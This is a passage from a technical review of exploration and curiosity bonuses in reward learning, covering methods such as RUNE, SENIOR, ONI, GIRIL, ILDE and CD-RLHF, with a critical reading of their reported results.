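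The individual differences are much weaker evidence. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, the runs without the bonus had a mean success rate of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what four runs that always succeed and one that never does would produce. All five runs with RUNE succeeded, so the whole difference may come from a single run. If one of the ten runs was going to fail whatever the method, there was an even chance that it would be one without the bonus. The same applies to Door Close with 500 labels.

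Tuning adds to the doubt, because Liang and colleagues report the best of three decay rates, while the agent without a bonus has none to tune. Suppose every run has a 20% chance of failing, with or without a bonus. The chance that five runs all succeed is then 33%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of three decay rates is 70%. If the researchers picked the decay rate separately for each task, some of the perfect scores in the table could be luck. Tuning is less likely to explain why RUNE never did worse.

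The bonus seemed more useful when there were fewer labels. When the researchers cut the labels per round from 50 to 10 on Window Close, the final success rate fell sharply without the bonus but stayed high with RUNE. On Door Open, using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

The same paper compares RUNE with three state-novelty bonuses, all added to PEBBLE: the distance bonus, the error of a forward model and the disagreement between forward models. All three generally sped up learning, and RUNE sped it up more on every task tested. RUNE's lead is the less certain finding, because all the bonuses used the same starting weight and the lead may partly reflect a weight that happened to suit RUNE.

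The scripted teacher's perfect consistency matters more for RUNE than for a state-novelty bonus, because RUNE computes its bonus from the reward models. With perfect labels, the models disagree mainly where they have little data. When labels come from people who contradict each other, models trained on different random batches may keep disagreeing for longer. The agent would then earn a bonus for behaviour that people judge inconsistently, even if they have already judged it many times. The gap between human and program labels on *Montezuma's Revenge* is a reason not to assume that results with a scripted teacher carry over to people.

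### Did the reward models themselves get better?

A higher success rate can come from a better reward model or from an agent that is better at finding reward. Liang and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the reward model directly, using EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC because watching a trained agent can give the wrong impression of its reward. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

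EPIC has to ignore differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. One of these is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score for states, such as how close the hand is to the handle. Over a long course of action these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. Every policy starts from the same place, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Two reward functions can thus look very different and still favour the same behaviour.

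The first step of the calculation removes any shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has raised the score Φ(s′), the first term goes up by γ times the increase and the average goes down by the same amount. The second step takes a sample of transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted values of the two reward functions. The distance is

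D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

which is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for opposite rewards. Correlation doesn't depend on zero point or scale, which suits rewards learned from preference labels, since such labels leave both loose. Shifting, rescaling and shaping are all changes that preserve the best policy, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) restates.

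On Door Open, RUNE's reward models came closer to the true reward by this measure than PEBBLE's did, and did so sooner. This suggests that the bonus improved the learned reward as well as the agent's search, because the agent collected more informative clips for labelling.

How much the result is worth depends on the sample of transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from training on the wrong reward. An agent that is optimal for one reward loses, as judged by the other, at most

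16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward and K is a number large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under the two optimal policies as in the sample. Liang and colleagues drew their sample from an arm that moved at random, and such an arm rarely opens a door. If a good agent makes open-door transitions a thousand times as often as the sample contains them, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is worthless. The measurement then mostly concerns how well the reward models judge aimless movement. In the other direction, Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results for quite different samples, and they used random behaviour themselves.

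*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a separate objection. The averages in the first step pair states drawn independently, so they can include impossible jumps, such as a door that is shut one moment and wide open the next. A reward model has never been trained on such jumps, so its outputs for them are unreliable. This should matter less for RUNE, whose reward models take only the current state and action as input.

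### Paying for rarely visited states that the labels favour

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) take a different view of where an agent should explore. In *SENIOR*, named after their method, they argue that a bonus for uncertainty still wastes time on places that have nothing to do with the task. Their bonus compares two densities at the position p of the robot's gripper:

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p)

f_P is the density of positions in a sample from the preference data, which the method takes to show what the teacher favours, and f_E is the density of positions in the agent's recent experience. The method then rescales g so that the lowest value in a store of sampled steps becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It multiplies the result by a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks, then adds this to the learned reward.

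Suppose the density near the drawer handle is 6 in the preference data and 2 in the agent's experience, so the ratio is 3. In a corner of the table where the arm often idles, the densities are 1 and 20, so the ratio is 0.05. If these are the highest and lowest ratios, the handle gets a bonus of 1 and the corner gets 0, while a position with a ratio of 1.5 gets 0.49. As the arm spends more time at the handle, f_E rises there and the ratio falls. The rescaling still always gives some position a bonus of 1, so only the shrinking weight makes the bonus fade overall.

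This design gives up part of a bonus's original purpose. A position that appears in no labelled clip has an f_P near 0, so it gets almost no bonus, however new it is. If the arm has never reached the handle, the bonus won't send it there. SENIOR relies on PEBBLE's exploration phase to get the first useful clips, then concentrates on what those clips contained. On the Door Lock task, SENIOR's visits clustered around the lock within 200,000 steps, while RUNE's did not.

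The method also changes which clips the teacher compares. It picks pairs in which the arm moves a good deal and in clearly different directions, since a person can judge these more easily than two clips of an arm that hardly moves. Both parts can be added to an existing method. Ni and colleagues added them to PEBBLE and to MRN (Meta-Reward-Net), a 2022 method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates match the labels. The average success rates over six Meta-World tasks, with 250 to 1,000 labels per task and five runs each, were as follows after a million steps:

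| Underlying method | No added bonus | With RUNE | With SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 60% | 86% |
| MRN | 54% | 70% | 97% |

The RUNE column shows a different team's test of that method, with far fewer labels on most tasks. On top of PEBBLE, RUNE raised the success rate on three tasks, left it at 60% on Door Open and lowered it on two. The larger drop was on Door Lock, from 82% to 54%. But the two agents also differed in how they chose clips to label. The comparison on top of MRN is cleaner, because both agents chose clips by disagreement. There RUNE raised the success rate on all six tasks, by 4 to 34 percentage points. This result is more convincing because the team had its own method to promote and little reason to favor RUNE.

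SENIOR's lead is large, but it comes from the bonus and the choice of clips together. Ni and colleagues found that each part alone did better than plain MRN, and that the two together did best. The choice of clips mattered most on Door Lock, and the bonus on Handle Press. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates and report the best, as Liang and colleagues did.

They also tested policies on a physical arm, after training them in simulation with a scripted teacher rather than human judges. For each method, they took the best policy from all its runs and tried it 20 times per task. SENIOR, built on MRN, opened a real door 85% of the time, against 40% for RUNE and 50% for PEBBLE. These trials test how well the trained policies work with a real arm and real sensors.

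Wrong labels are a particular risk for a bonus of this kind. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, success fell sharply on both tasks they tested. That test used their rule for choosing clips without the bonus. The bonus could make the damage worse, because wrong labels could distort both the learned reward and the map of favoured positions, and both would then reward the agent for going to the wrong place.

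### A learned reward as the bonus

In RUNE and SENIOR, the learned reward represents the task and the bonus helps the agent explore. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a learned reward as the bonus, with labels from a language model. Its system, ONI, plays *NetHack*, a dungeon game with very long episodes and, on most tasks, very sparse rewards. The game supplies the extrinsic reward, such as 50 for finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon.

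As the agent plays, the game prints short messages such as "You kill the goblin!". In ONI, a language model labels some of these as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. The simplest version stores the labels in a table and gives a reward of 1 for messages labeled helpful and 0 for all others, including unlabeled ones. The second version trains a network on the labels so that it can also classify new messages. In the third, the language model picks the better of two messages, and a reward model is fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Only this version uses preference labels in the strict sense, and it did not perform significantly better than the second. The language model labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees, because the game runs much faster than the model can read.

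ONI then divides the learned reward by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The first goblin earns a reward of 1, the second 0.125 and the third about 0.04. The agent soon gets almost nothing for repeating one approved action, which guards against the kind of trap that may have caused the reward pits on Atari.

Over five runs of two billion steps each, agents trained only on the game's reward did reasonably well when that reward was the running score. They failed completely on the three sparse-reward tasks: finding the Oracle, reaching the staircase on the third level, and reaching the one on the fourth. All versions of ONI did much better on these. The second version also matched Motif, an earlier system, on every task except finding the Oracle, although Motif needs a large set of messages collected in advance. Zheng and colleagues left state-novelty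 bonuses out of the comparison because the team behind Motif had found that random network distillation and two other such bonuses did not improve performance on these tasks. Novelty alone is a poor guide in *NetHack* because the game has so many new things to see.

The language model's judgement may contribute less than these results suggest. Another bonus, which measured how similar the words of a message were to a written description of the goal, did nearly as well as ONI. Without the division by N³, this bonus had a success rate of zero on all three sparse tasks. On these tasks, a rough measure of relevance was almost enough to match ONI, provided that the bonus fell with repetition.

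ONI and the word-similarity bonus produced different results when the goal was harder to express by word similarity. Zheng and colleagues removed the game's reward and trained agents on two instructions: collect gold without killing monsters, and kill monsters without collecting gold. With the word-similarity bonus, the two agents behaved almost identically, presumably because both instructions mention gold and monsters. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

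## Do bonuses help when the reward comes from demonstrations?

A reward learned from demonstrations conflicts with a novelty bonus. A GAIL reward encourages the agent to stay close to the expert's behaviour, while the bonus encourages it to move away. On Atari games, agents trained with an added novelty bonus score several times as much as the experts they learned from. Most of that gain comes from the bonus rather than from imitation, so the scores don't show that the agents worked out what the experts were trying to do.

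### The same error with opposite signs

The error of a prediction model can reward either staying or leaving. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) takes the two networks of random network distillation and trains the predictor only on the expert's states and actions. The reward is

exp(−σ · error)

where σ is a scaling constant. With σ = 1, an action typical of the expert, with an error near 0, earns 1, and an unfamiliar one with an error of 3 earns 0.05. The agent therefore stays close to the expert. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also uses the error to penalise departures from expert data, for agents that learn from stored recordings. *Curiosity-Diffuser* (2025) describes this as using novelty estimation in the opposite direction, to discourage an imitating agent from entering situations unlike its training data.

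Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, reward a high error instead. Their method, GIRIL (Generative Intrinsic Reward driven Imitation Learning), first trains a generative model on the expert's recording. The model has two parts. An encoder looks at the screens before and after a step and infers the action, and a decoder takes a screen and an action and predicts the next screen. The researchers then freeze the model and train a new agent on the reward

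λ · ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

where ŝ′ is the predicted next screen, s′ is the actual one and λ is a weight. GIRIL has no discriminator and no other reward for resembling the expert. An agent that repeated the recording exactly would earn very little, because the model has trained on those very steps.

The reward also doesn't fade, unlike the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's, because the model is frozen. Apart from any rescaling, a room that the model predicts badly is as rewarding on the thousandth visit as on the first.

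### What GIRIL takes from the expert

Yu and colleagues argue that even a very short recording contains the player's intentions, and that an agent with some notion of these and an incentive to explore should outperform the player. The encoder plays no direct part in the main results, although it is the most obvious place for intentions to enter because it is trained partly to match the expert's actions. GIRIL can give the decoder a mixture of the agent's real action and the encoder's guess, but the main scores come from giving it only the real action. The reward then depends only on the decoder, which predicts how the game responds to an action.

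The experts in these experiments were programs trained on the true game score for 10 million steps. Each recording ended when the expert lost its first life, after 562 to 1,875 steps. Yu and colleagues trained the imitating agents for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. They compared GIRIL with CDIL (curiosity-driven imitation learning), which replaces GIRIL's generative model with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Both methods train these models only on the recording. VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use.

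| Game | Expert | GIRIL | CDIL | VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 734 | 993 | 669 | 549 |
| Beam Rider | 2,448 | 3,202 | 2,557 | 2,864 |
| Breakout | 346 | 427 | 369 | 36 |
| Q*bert | 13,442 | 42,706 | 30,071 | 10,862 |
| Seaquest | 1,899 | 2,022 | 898 | 313 |
| Kung Fu Master | 23,489 | 23,544 | 17,292 | 24,616 |

GIRIL beat the expert on all six games, CDIL on three and VAIL on two. Yu and colleagues think CDIL did worse because its model overfits the short recordings.

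Some of these results depend on settings that a person couldn't have chosen without the game score. GIRIL used a standardised reward on five games but the raw reward on *Seaquest*, where the standardised version scored only 732. VAIL's scores also depend on its settings. Loosening its information limit raised its score from 313 to 1,747 on *Seaquest* and from 10,862 to 54,247 on *Q\*bert*, where the new score is higher than GIRIL's.

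Longer recordings did not help GIRIL on the two games where Yu and colleagues tried them. With one, five and ten complete games from the expert, it scored 414, 384 and 415 on *Breakout*, and its score on *Space Invaders* fell from 1,074 to 910. An agent that was learning the player's intentions should do better, or at least no worse, with ten times the evidence. On a simulated balancing task, however, GAIL's score rose from 1,409 with one recording to 8,842 with ten.

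### ILDE's three rewards

Two of GIRIL's creators later helped to design a method that puts the imitation reward back. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call it ILDE, for Imitation Learning with Double Exploration. It looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as small as possible, under whichever reward function r makes it largest:

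J(expert, r) − J(π, r) − λ · Int(π)

J is the expected total reward of a policy under r, so the first two terms measure how far the agent falls short of the expert. Int(π) is the expected total prediction error of a model trained on the demonstrations when the agent follows π. Subtracting it encourages the agent to depart from the demonstrations.

The weight λ controls how far the agent should depart from the expert. The value of a policy is its shortfall minus λ times its total error, and lower values are better. Suppose a faithful copy of the expert has a shortfall of 0 and a total error of 1, while a more exploratory policy has a shortfall of 3 and a total error of 2. With λ = 2, the copy is better, with a value of −2 against −1. With λ = 10, the exploratory policy is better, with a value of −17 against −10. Without the error term, the expert's own policy would be the best. Zhao and colleagues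 state that their best policy deliberately differs from the expert's, because they want to outperform the expert.

In the version they ran, the agent receives this reward at each step:

−ln(1 − D) + λ · ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² + log(‖y − yₖ‖ + 1)

The three terms are a discriminator reward from VAIL, GIRIL's prediction error, and the distance bonus of Seo and colleagues. The distance bonus here compares each state only with others in the same batch of recent play. "Double exploration" refers to the two bonuses: one rewards moving away from the expert's recording, and the other rewards moving away from the agent's own recent states. The researchers set λ to 10 without tuning it and did not reduce it during training.

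### What the regret theorem covers

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the agent's successive policies fall short of the best policy for the objective above. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after T episodes is at most about

H^(8/3) · d^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + ε · T

H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures the complexity of the functions the agent uses to estimate future reward. ε is an upper bound on the difference between the average return in the recordings and the expert's true expected return, for every reward function under consideration.

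Dividing by T gives the average regret per episode. The first part then halves when the number of episodes grows eightfold. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with H⁸, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by 256. The second part stays at ε however long training lasts. A few seconds from a long game are unlikely to give a good estimate of the expert's return over the whole game, so ε may be large in the setting that the experiments test.

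The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for the combined objective, but doesn't establish how well that policy does at the actual task. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that it will outperform the expert. They also warn that their analysis doesn't apply directly to the practical version of ILDE. The algorithm in the theorem learns the reward differently, uses a different exploration bonus and updates the policy by a different rule, and they consider it too computationally demanding to run at scale. The evidence for ILDE in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

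### Most of the gain survives without the imitation reward

The Atari test used six games, and the agents saw only 10% of a one-life recording, or about 12 to 200 steps. The experts were again programs trained on the true score for 10 million steps, and the imitating agents trained for 50 million. Zhao and colleagues also removed each of ILDE's rewards in turn. The table gives average scores over ten runs per game, as multiples of the expert's score.

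| Agent | Imitation reward | Prediction error | Distance bonus | Average score | Games above expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAIL | yes | no | no | 0.37 | 1 |
| ILDE without prediction error | yes | no | yes | 0.64 | 2 |
| ILDE without distance bonus | yes | yes | no | 3.50 | 4 |
| ILDE without imitation reward | no | yes | yes | 4.71 | 5 |
| GIRIL | no | yes | no | 4.87 | 5 |
| Full ILDE | yes | yes | yes | 5.33 | 6 |

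The prediction error accounts for most of the difference. Every agent that received it averaged at least 3.5 times the expert's score, and neither agent without it reached the expert's average. The imitation reward had no consistent effect. Adding it to the two bonuses raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33, but adding it to GIRIL lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50.

Even the increase to 5.33 may be chance. On *Beam Rider*, the average was 11,453 with or without the imitation reward, and on *Krull* the agent scored less with it. The largest contribution to the increase came from *Q\*bert*, where the agent averaged 70,566 with the imitation reward and 54,169 without it, with standard deviations of about 75,000 and 68,000. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 32,000, twice the difference itself. Excluding *Q\*bert*, the averages across games are 4.1 with the imitation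 reward and 4.0 without it. Full ILDE beat the expert on every game, but its lead on *Star Gunner* may also be chance, since it averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495, with a standard deviation of 38,557.

The row for ILDE without prediction error is the most direct test of adding an ordinary state-novelty bonus to an imitation reward. Such a bonus should help most early on, when the discriminator gives the agent little guidance. The bonus raised the average score on *Beam Rider* from 91 to 3,233 and on *Q\*bert* from 3,754 to 10,849, but lowered it on *Krull* from 7,937 to 857 and on *Demon Attack* from 979 to 143. VAIL may have had too little data here for any bonus to make it work well. IQ-Learn, a different imitation method, also did poorly on the same recordings.

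The remaining bonus may still come from the expert, since GIRIL's model trains on the expert's recording. It could, for instance, mark the opening of the game as familiar and push the agent towards later stages. But that would require only a record of where the expert had been, not information about what the expert wanted.

A test with noisy demonstrations on *Beam Rider* supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues trained ILDE on demonstrations in which they had replaced a fraction of the expert's actions with random ones. With half of the actions random, the agent scored 10,735, against 11,453 with a clean recording. They present this as robustness, which would be useful in practice. The small drop in score also suggests that the agent made little use of the expert's choices, because random actions carry no information about a player's aims, yet a model can learn from them how the game responds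 to the controls as well as it can from skilled actions. This was one game, and a recording of a purely random player would be a more decisive test.

Removing the prediction error term lowered ILDE's score more than changing the term's weight, λ. On *Beam Rider*, ILDE scored 12,600 with λ = 2, 8,973 with λ = 20, and 3,233 without the term.

### Smaller gains in robot control

Zhao and colleagues also tested ILDE on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with four recordings per task and ten runs.

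| Task | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −499 ± 183 | −60 ± 24 | −51 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 1,264 ± 783 | 1,447 ± 273 | 1,878 ± 690 |
| Walker2d | 879 ± 825 | 997 ± 575 | 998 ± 694 |
| HumanoidStandup | 52,635 ± 6,370 | 76,134 ± 10,826 | 77,887 ± 6,123 |

ILDE had the best average on all four tasks, but its lead over GIRIL is small on three and practically absent on Walker2d. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their bonus suits tasks where the true reward is more closely aligned with seeking novelty, and they list the method's assumption of this alignment as a limitation. They attribute its scores partly to the alignment and partly to extrapolating the expert's intention. Their ablations support the first explanation much more than the second.

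Other work on robot movement uses novelty for more specific purposes. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rewards behaviour that differs from a large archive of earlier behaviour. Its goal is for a robot to learn many ways of moving from a few demonstrations, which includes departing from what the expert did. In *Think on your feet* (2025), a robot receives a task reward and a count bonus for trying unusual joint angles, while imitation keeps its gait human-like. The task reward and the imitation show which of the new movements are useful.

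### Curiosity with no task at all

If novelty and score coincide in these games, an agent that seeks novelty should be able to score without demonstrations. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was the prediction error of a forward model that kept learning as they played. The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

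The agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when the forward model used features learned as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and in 70% when it used random features. In some games, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent looking for surprises therefore avoids dying and breaks bricks, which earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score often rises with novelty because designers build games to lead players through new material.

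They also found exceptions. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but it had no reason to follow the racetrack used to measure its progress. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Long rallies contain many events to predict, but winning a point requires ending the rally.

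Some of ILDE's scores may also come from rewarding survival. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, so they let their agents' returns continue past the end of the game. None of ILDE's three rewards can be negative. If its returns stop at game over, as they do in most training, the agent gains by staying alive, regardless of what the expert did. Comparing ILDE with an agent that gets a constant reward of 1 would show how much this contributes to its scores.

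The comparison with pure curiosity is limited because beating random play is much easier than beating ILDE's experts, and the two studies trained their agents differently. GIRIL's frozen model might give a steadier or better-directed reward than ordinary curiosity, but testing this would require running both methods on the same games for the same number of steps.

A defender of these methods could reply that novelty is part of what players want. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compared three intrinsic objectives with task reward and with similarity to human behaviour. All three correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward, and correlations within individual environments were positive in 23 of 24 cases. A curious agent may therefore play somewhat like a person without having seen that person play, so the resemblance can't show that it learned from a demonstration.

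### Demonstrations matter more when the goal is fixed

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, found that removing the demonstrations did hurt. Their agents moved through three grid worlds, an empty room, a room with a key and a locked door, and a maze of four rooms, and the environment gave a reward only at a goal square. Each agent also had one demonstration, and its reward was

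r_goal + λ_d · ln D + λ_c · r_curiosity

where D is the discriminator's output, as in GAIL, and r_curiosity lies between 0 and 1. Without the demonstration term, the agent did worse in all three worlds. In the maze, the full method reached an average return of 0.96, against 0.29 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the goal reward alone.

The method differs from ILDE in two ways. The goal reward stays in the sum, so that surprises far from the goal don't count as success, and the curiosity weight is a tenth of the demonstration weight. In the empty room the weights were 0.001 and 0.01, so curiosity could add at most 0.001 per step, while a fall in D from 0.86 to 0.14 lowered the demonstration reward by about 0.018. The bonus could influence the agent when it had no other signal, but it was too small to make up for abandoning the expert's style.

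Chen and Xu checked whether agents kept that style. They trained separate agents on two different demonstrations in the empty room and used a discriminator to score how expert-like each agent looked. With the first demonstration, the agent averaged 0.859, the expert 0.910 and a random policy 0.135. With the second, the scores were 0.550, 0.586 and 0.194. The measure favors the agents because they were trained to raise this kind of score, but it assesses resemblance to a particular expert separately from success at the task.

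### A test of whether the agent understood the expert

Outscoring the expert is weak evidence that an agent has learned the demonstrator's goal when seeking novelty alone tends to raise the score. In the GIRIL and ILDE experiments, the experts were trained to maximise points and the agents were also scored in points, so an agent that had learned the goal and one that only sought novelty could get the same score.

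A test in a warehouse with nine rooms would distinguish between them. In one recording, the expert carries boxes slowly between two rooms and never enters the other seven, although their doors are open. The true reward is 1 for each box delivered, minus 1 for each visit to one of the other seven rooms. An agent that had learned this reward could outperform the expert by carrying boxes faster. In another recording from the same warehouse, an inspector walks through all nine rooms, and the true reward is for visiting each room regularly.

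An agent that learns what its expert wants should deliver boxes after the first recording and make rounds after the second. GIRIL's reward encourages the opposite. After the box-carrier's recording, its model is likely to predict the seven unvisited rooms worst, so the agent can gain the most reward by going there. After the inspector's recording, all nine rooms are familiar, so the agent has less reason to make the rounds. With ILDE, the outcome would depend on whether the imitation reward outweighed the prediction error at the researchers' chosen λ.

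## Do curiosity bonuses help language models trained from feedback?

Exploration bonuses make a language model's answers more varied, and in some experiments on maths problems they have raised accuracy by a few points. There is little evidence so far that people prefer the more varied answers. A language model writes fluent answers before reinforcement learning starts, so it usually earns some reward straight away, whereas a robot arm may need a bonus to find any reward at all. Researchers using learned rewards add a bonus to language model training mainly because RLHF leaves the model giving much the same answer every time.

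### What counts as new in a text

In RLHF, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The current text and the added token fully determine the next text, so adding "drawer" to "open the" always gives "open the drawer". A forward model that predicted the next text would therefore have nothing to learn.

Counting visits fails for language models, as it does for video game screens, because a half-written answer of fifty tokens almost never repeats. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this in *CDE* by grouping similar maths solutions. For each solution, they took a list of numbers from the model's last layer, reduced it to a short code and counted how often that code came up. Most solutions got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

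The methods that work better measure novelty differently. Some use a network's error in predicting a language model's internal representation of the text. Others use how improbable the text was under the model that wrote it.

### Why RLHF narrows the range of answers

If one answer scores slightly higher than all the others, the policy with the highest expected reward gives that answer every time. The KL penalty softens this. With c for the constant in the penalty and R for the learned reward, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

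p_ref · exp(R / c)

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes two summaries equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With c = 0.05, the best policy writes the first summary 88% of the time, and with c = 0.1 it does so 73% of the time. A gap of 0.1 may well be smaller than the reward model's own error, yet it is enough to make one of two good summaries rare.

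*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that high-reward samples drive the narrowing. The researchers split the training data by reward and trained on each half for one pass. Training on the high-reward half left the model much more certain of its first token than training on the low-reward half did. With longer training, the model's answers to the same prompt became steadily more alike.

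A lack of variety in a model's answers does little harm when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem in story writing or brainstorming, where a person may ask for ten ideas and get the same idea worded ten ways.

### How CD-RLHF works

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to text. Their method, CD-RLHF, works token by token. The frozen reference model reads the text so far, and its last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state. A small network φ compresses this list. A second small network takes the compressed list, together with the trained model's representation of the chosen token, and predicts what φ will produce once the token is in place. The bonus is half the size of the error:

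½ · ‖φ̂(text with the token) − φ(text with the token)‖

Both small networks keep training on the model's answers, so the error shrinks for familiar kinds of text.

The bonus is zero when the model picks its most probable token, so only about 20% of tokens can receive one. Sun and colleagues also tried applying the bonus to every token. The resulting summaries were no more varied than with the restricted bonus, and their reward model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, below the 0.90 of ordinary RLHF.

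They then whiten the bonus. Suppose an answer has five tokens with bonuses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation 0.4, so ordinary whitening over these five tokens turns the zeros into −0.5 and the 1 into 2. With a bonus weight β of 0.04, the unlikely token earns 0.08 and each likely token costs 0.02. The total reward at each token is

β · bonus − c · KL penalty

and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole answer. Sun and colleagues used weights between 0.04 and 0.08, because the raw bonus was much larger than the other rewards.

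It is unclear how much the prediction error matters in this design. Pathak and colleagues trained φ on a separate task, inferring the action, which forces it to keep useful information. Sun and colleagues describe only the prediction loss, which would be zero if φ represented every text the same way. Restricting the bonus to unlikely tokens might account for much of the effect. A fixed reward for every token except the most likely one would be a useful comparison.

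### More varied wording, and less change in meaning

Sun and colleagues trained four small models on two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people compared. UltraFeedback contains instructions with answers rated by GPT-4 rather than by people. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 2,000 test prompts.

The table shows the results for summaries. The distinct n-gram score is higher when the ten answers repeat fewer sequences of one to five tokens. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with a separate network that compares sentences. The "recovered" columns show the share of the diversity lost under RLHF that the bonus restored.

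| Model | Distinct n-grams before RLHF | After RLHF | With bonus | Wording recovered | Meaning recovered | Reward score, RLHF / with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 37% | 18% | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 8% | 6% | 2.02 / 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 36% | 8% | 1.14 / 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 51% | 11% | 3.33 / 3.49 |

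RLHF roughly halved the distinct n-gram score of Gemma-2B, and the bonus restored a little over a third of the drop. The bonus restored very little on Gemma-7B, the largest model. Size may not be the reason, since the researchers trained that model differently, updating only a small set of added weights. On all four models, the bonus restored less variety in meaning than in wording.

The results were different for instructions. RLHF had reduced the variety of wording only slightly, and had increased it on Gemma-7B. With the bonus, three of the four models used more varied wording than before RLHF. The bonus also restored between 17% and 48% of the lost variety in meaning. Reward scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.11.

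One printed example suggests that some of the variety in summaries comes from invented details. In the post being summarised, a 23-year-old linguistics graduate asks whether to take on debt for a master's degree. After ordinary RLHF, the five summaries shown are similar and mostly faithful. With the bonus, one summary says the writer is female, another says the application is for next fall, and a third lists pharmacy and paediatric psychology among the writer's interests. None of this is in the post. The bonus rewards unlikely tokens whether they form a fresh phrase or an invented fact, so only the learned reward can distinguish between the two.

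### Are the answers still as good?

Sun and colleagues conclude that answers from CD-RLHF fit human preferences about as well as those from ordinary RLHF. Their main evidence is that both methods earn similar scores from the reward model used in training. This shows that the bonus did not stop the policy from earning the learned reward, but the scores would also be similar if both policies exploited the same mistake in the reward model.

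The researchers also had GPT-4 and people compare sets of answers, but mostly on which set was more diverse. GPT-4 picked CD-RLHF's set in 46% to 58% of cases for summaries and in 62% on average for instructions. The human judges, who saw 25 prompts per dataset, found CD-RLHF's answers more diverse for every model.

A smaller test did compare quality. GPT-4 chose between summaries of 50 Reddit posts from each version of Llama-3.2-3B, and CD-RLHF won 27 to 23. If the two versions were equally good, CD-RLHF would still lead by at least that much about a third of the time. The test also favours a model with more varied summaries, because each summary was the one the reward model scored highest out of ten. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A model with the same mean but a 20% wider spread therefore gains 0.31 of a standard deviation,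 even though its typical summary is no better.

MT-Bench provides better evidence. It is a set of two-turn conversations that the models had not trained on, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten. The overall score rose for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.47 points. GPT-4 was not the reward model, and the gains make it unlikely that the bonus did broad damage. But these models had trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so both the reward and the test depend on GPT-4's judgments. On TL;DR, where people supplied the labels, the 27 to 23 result is the only direct comparison of quality with ordinary RLHF that doesn't rely on the reward model.

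### A checker in place of the reward model

Dai and colleagues used bonuses on maths problems, where a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or −1. This avoids errors from a learned reward, so the experiment tests more directly whether exploration leads to better answers.

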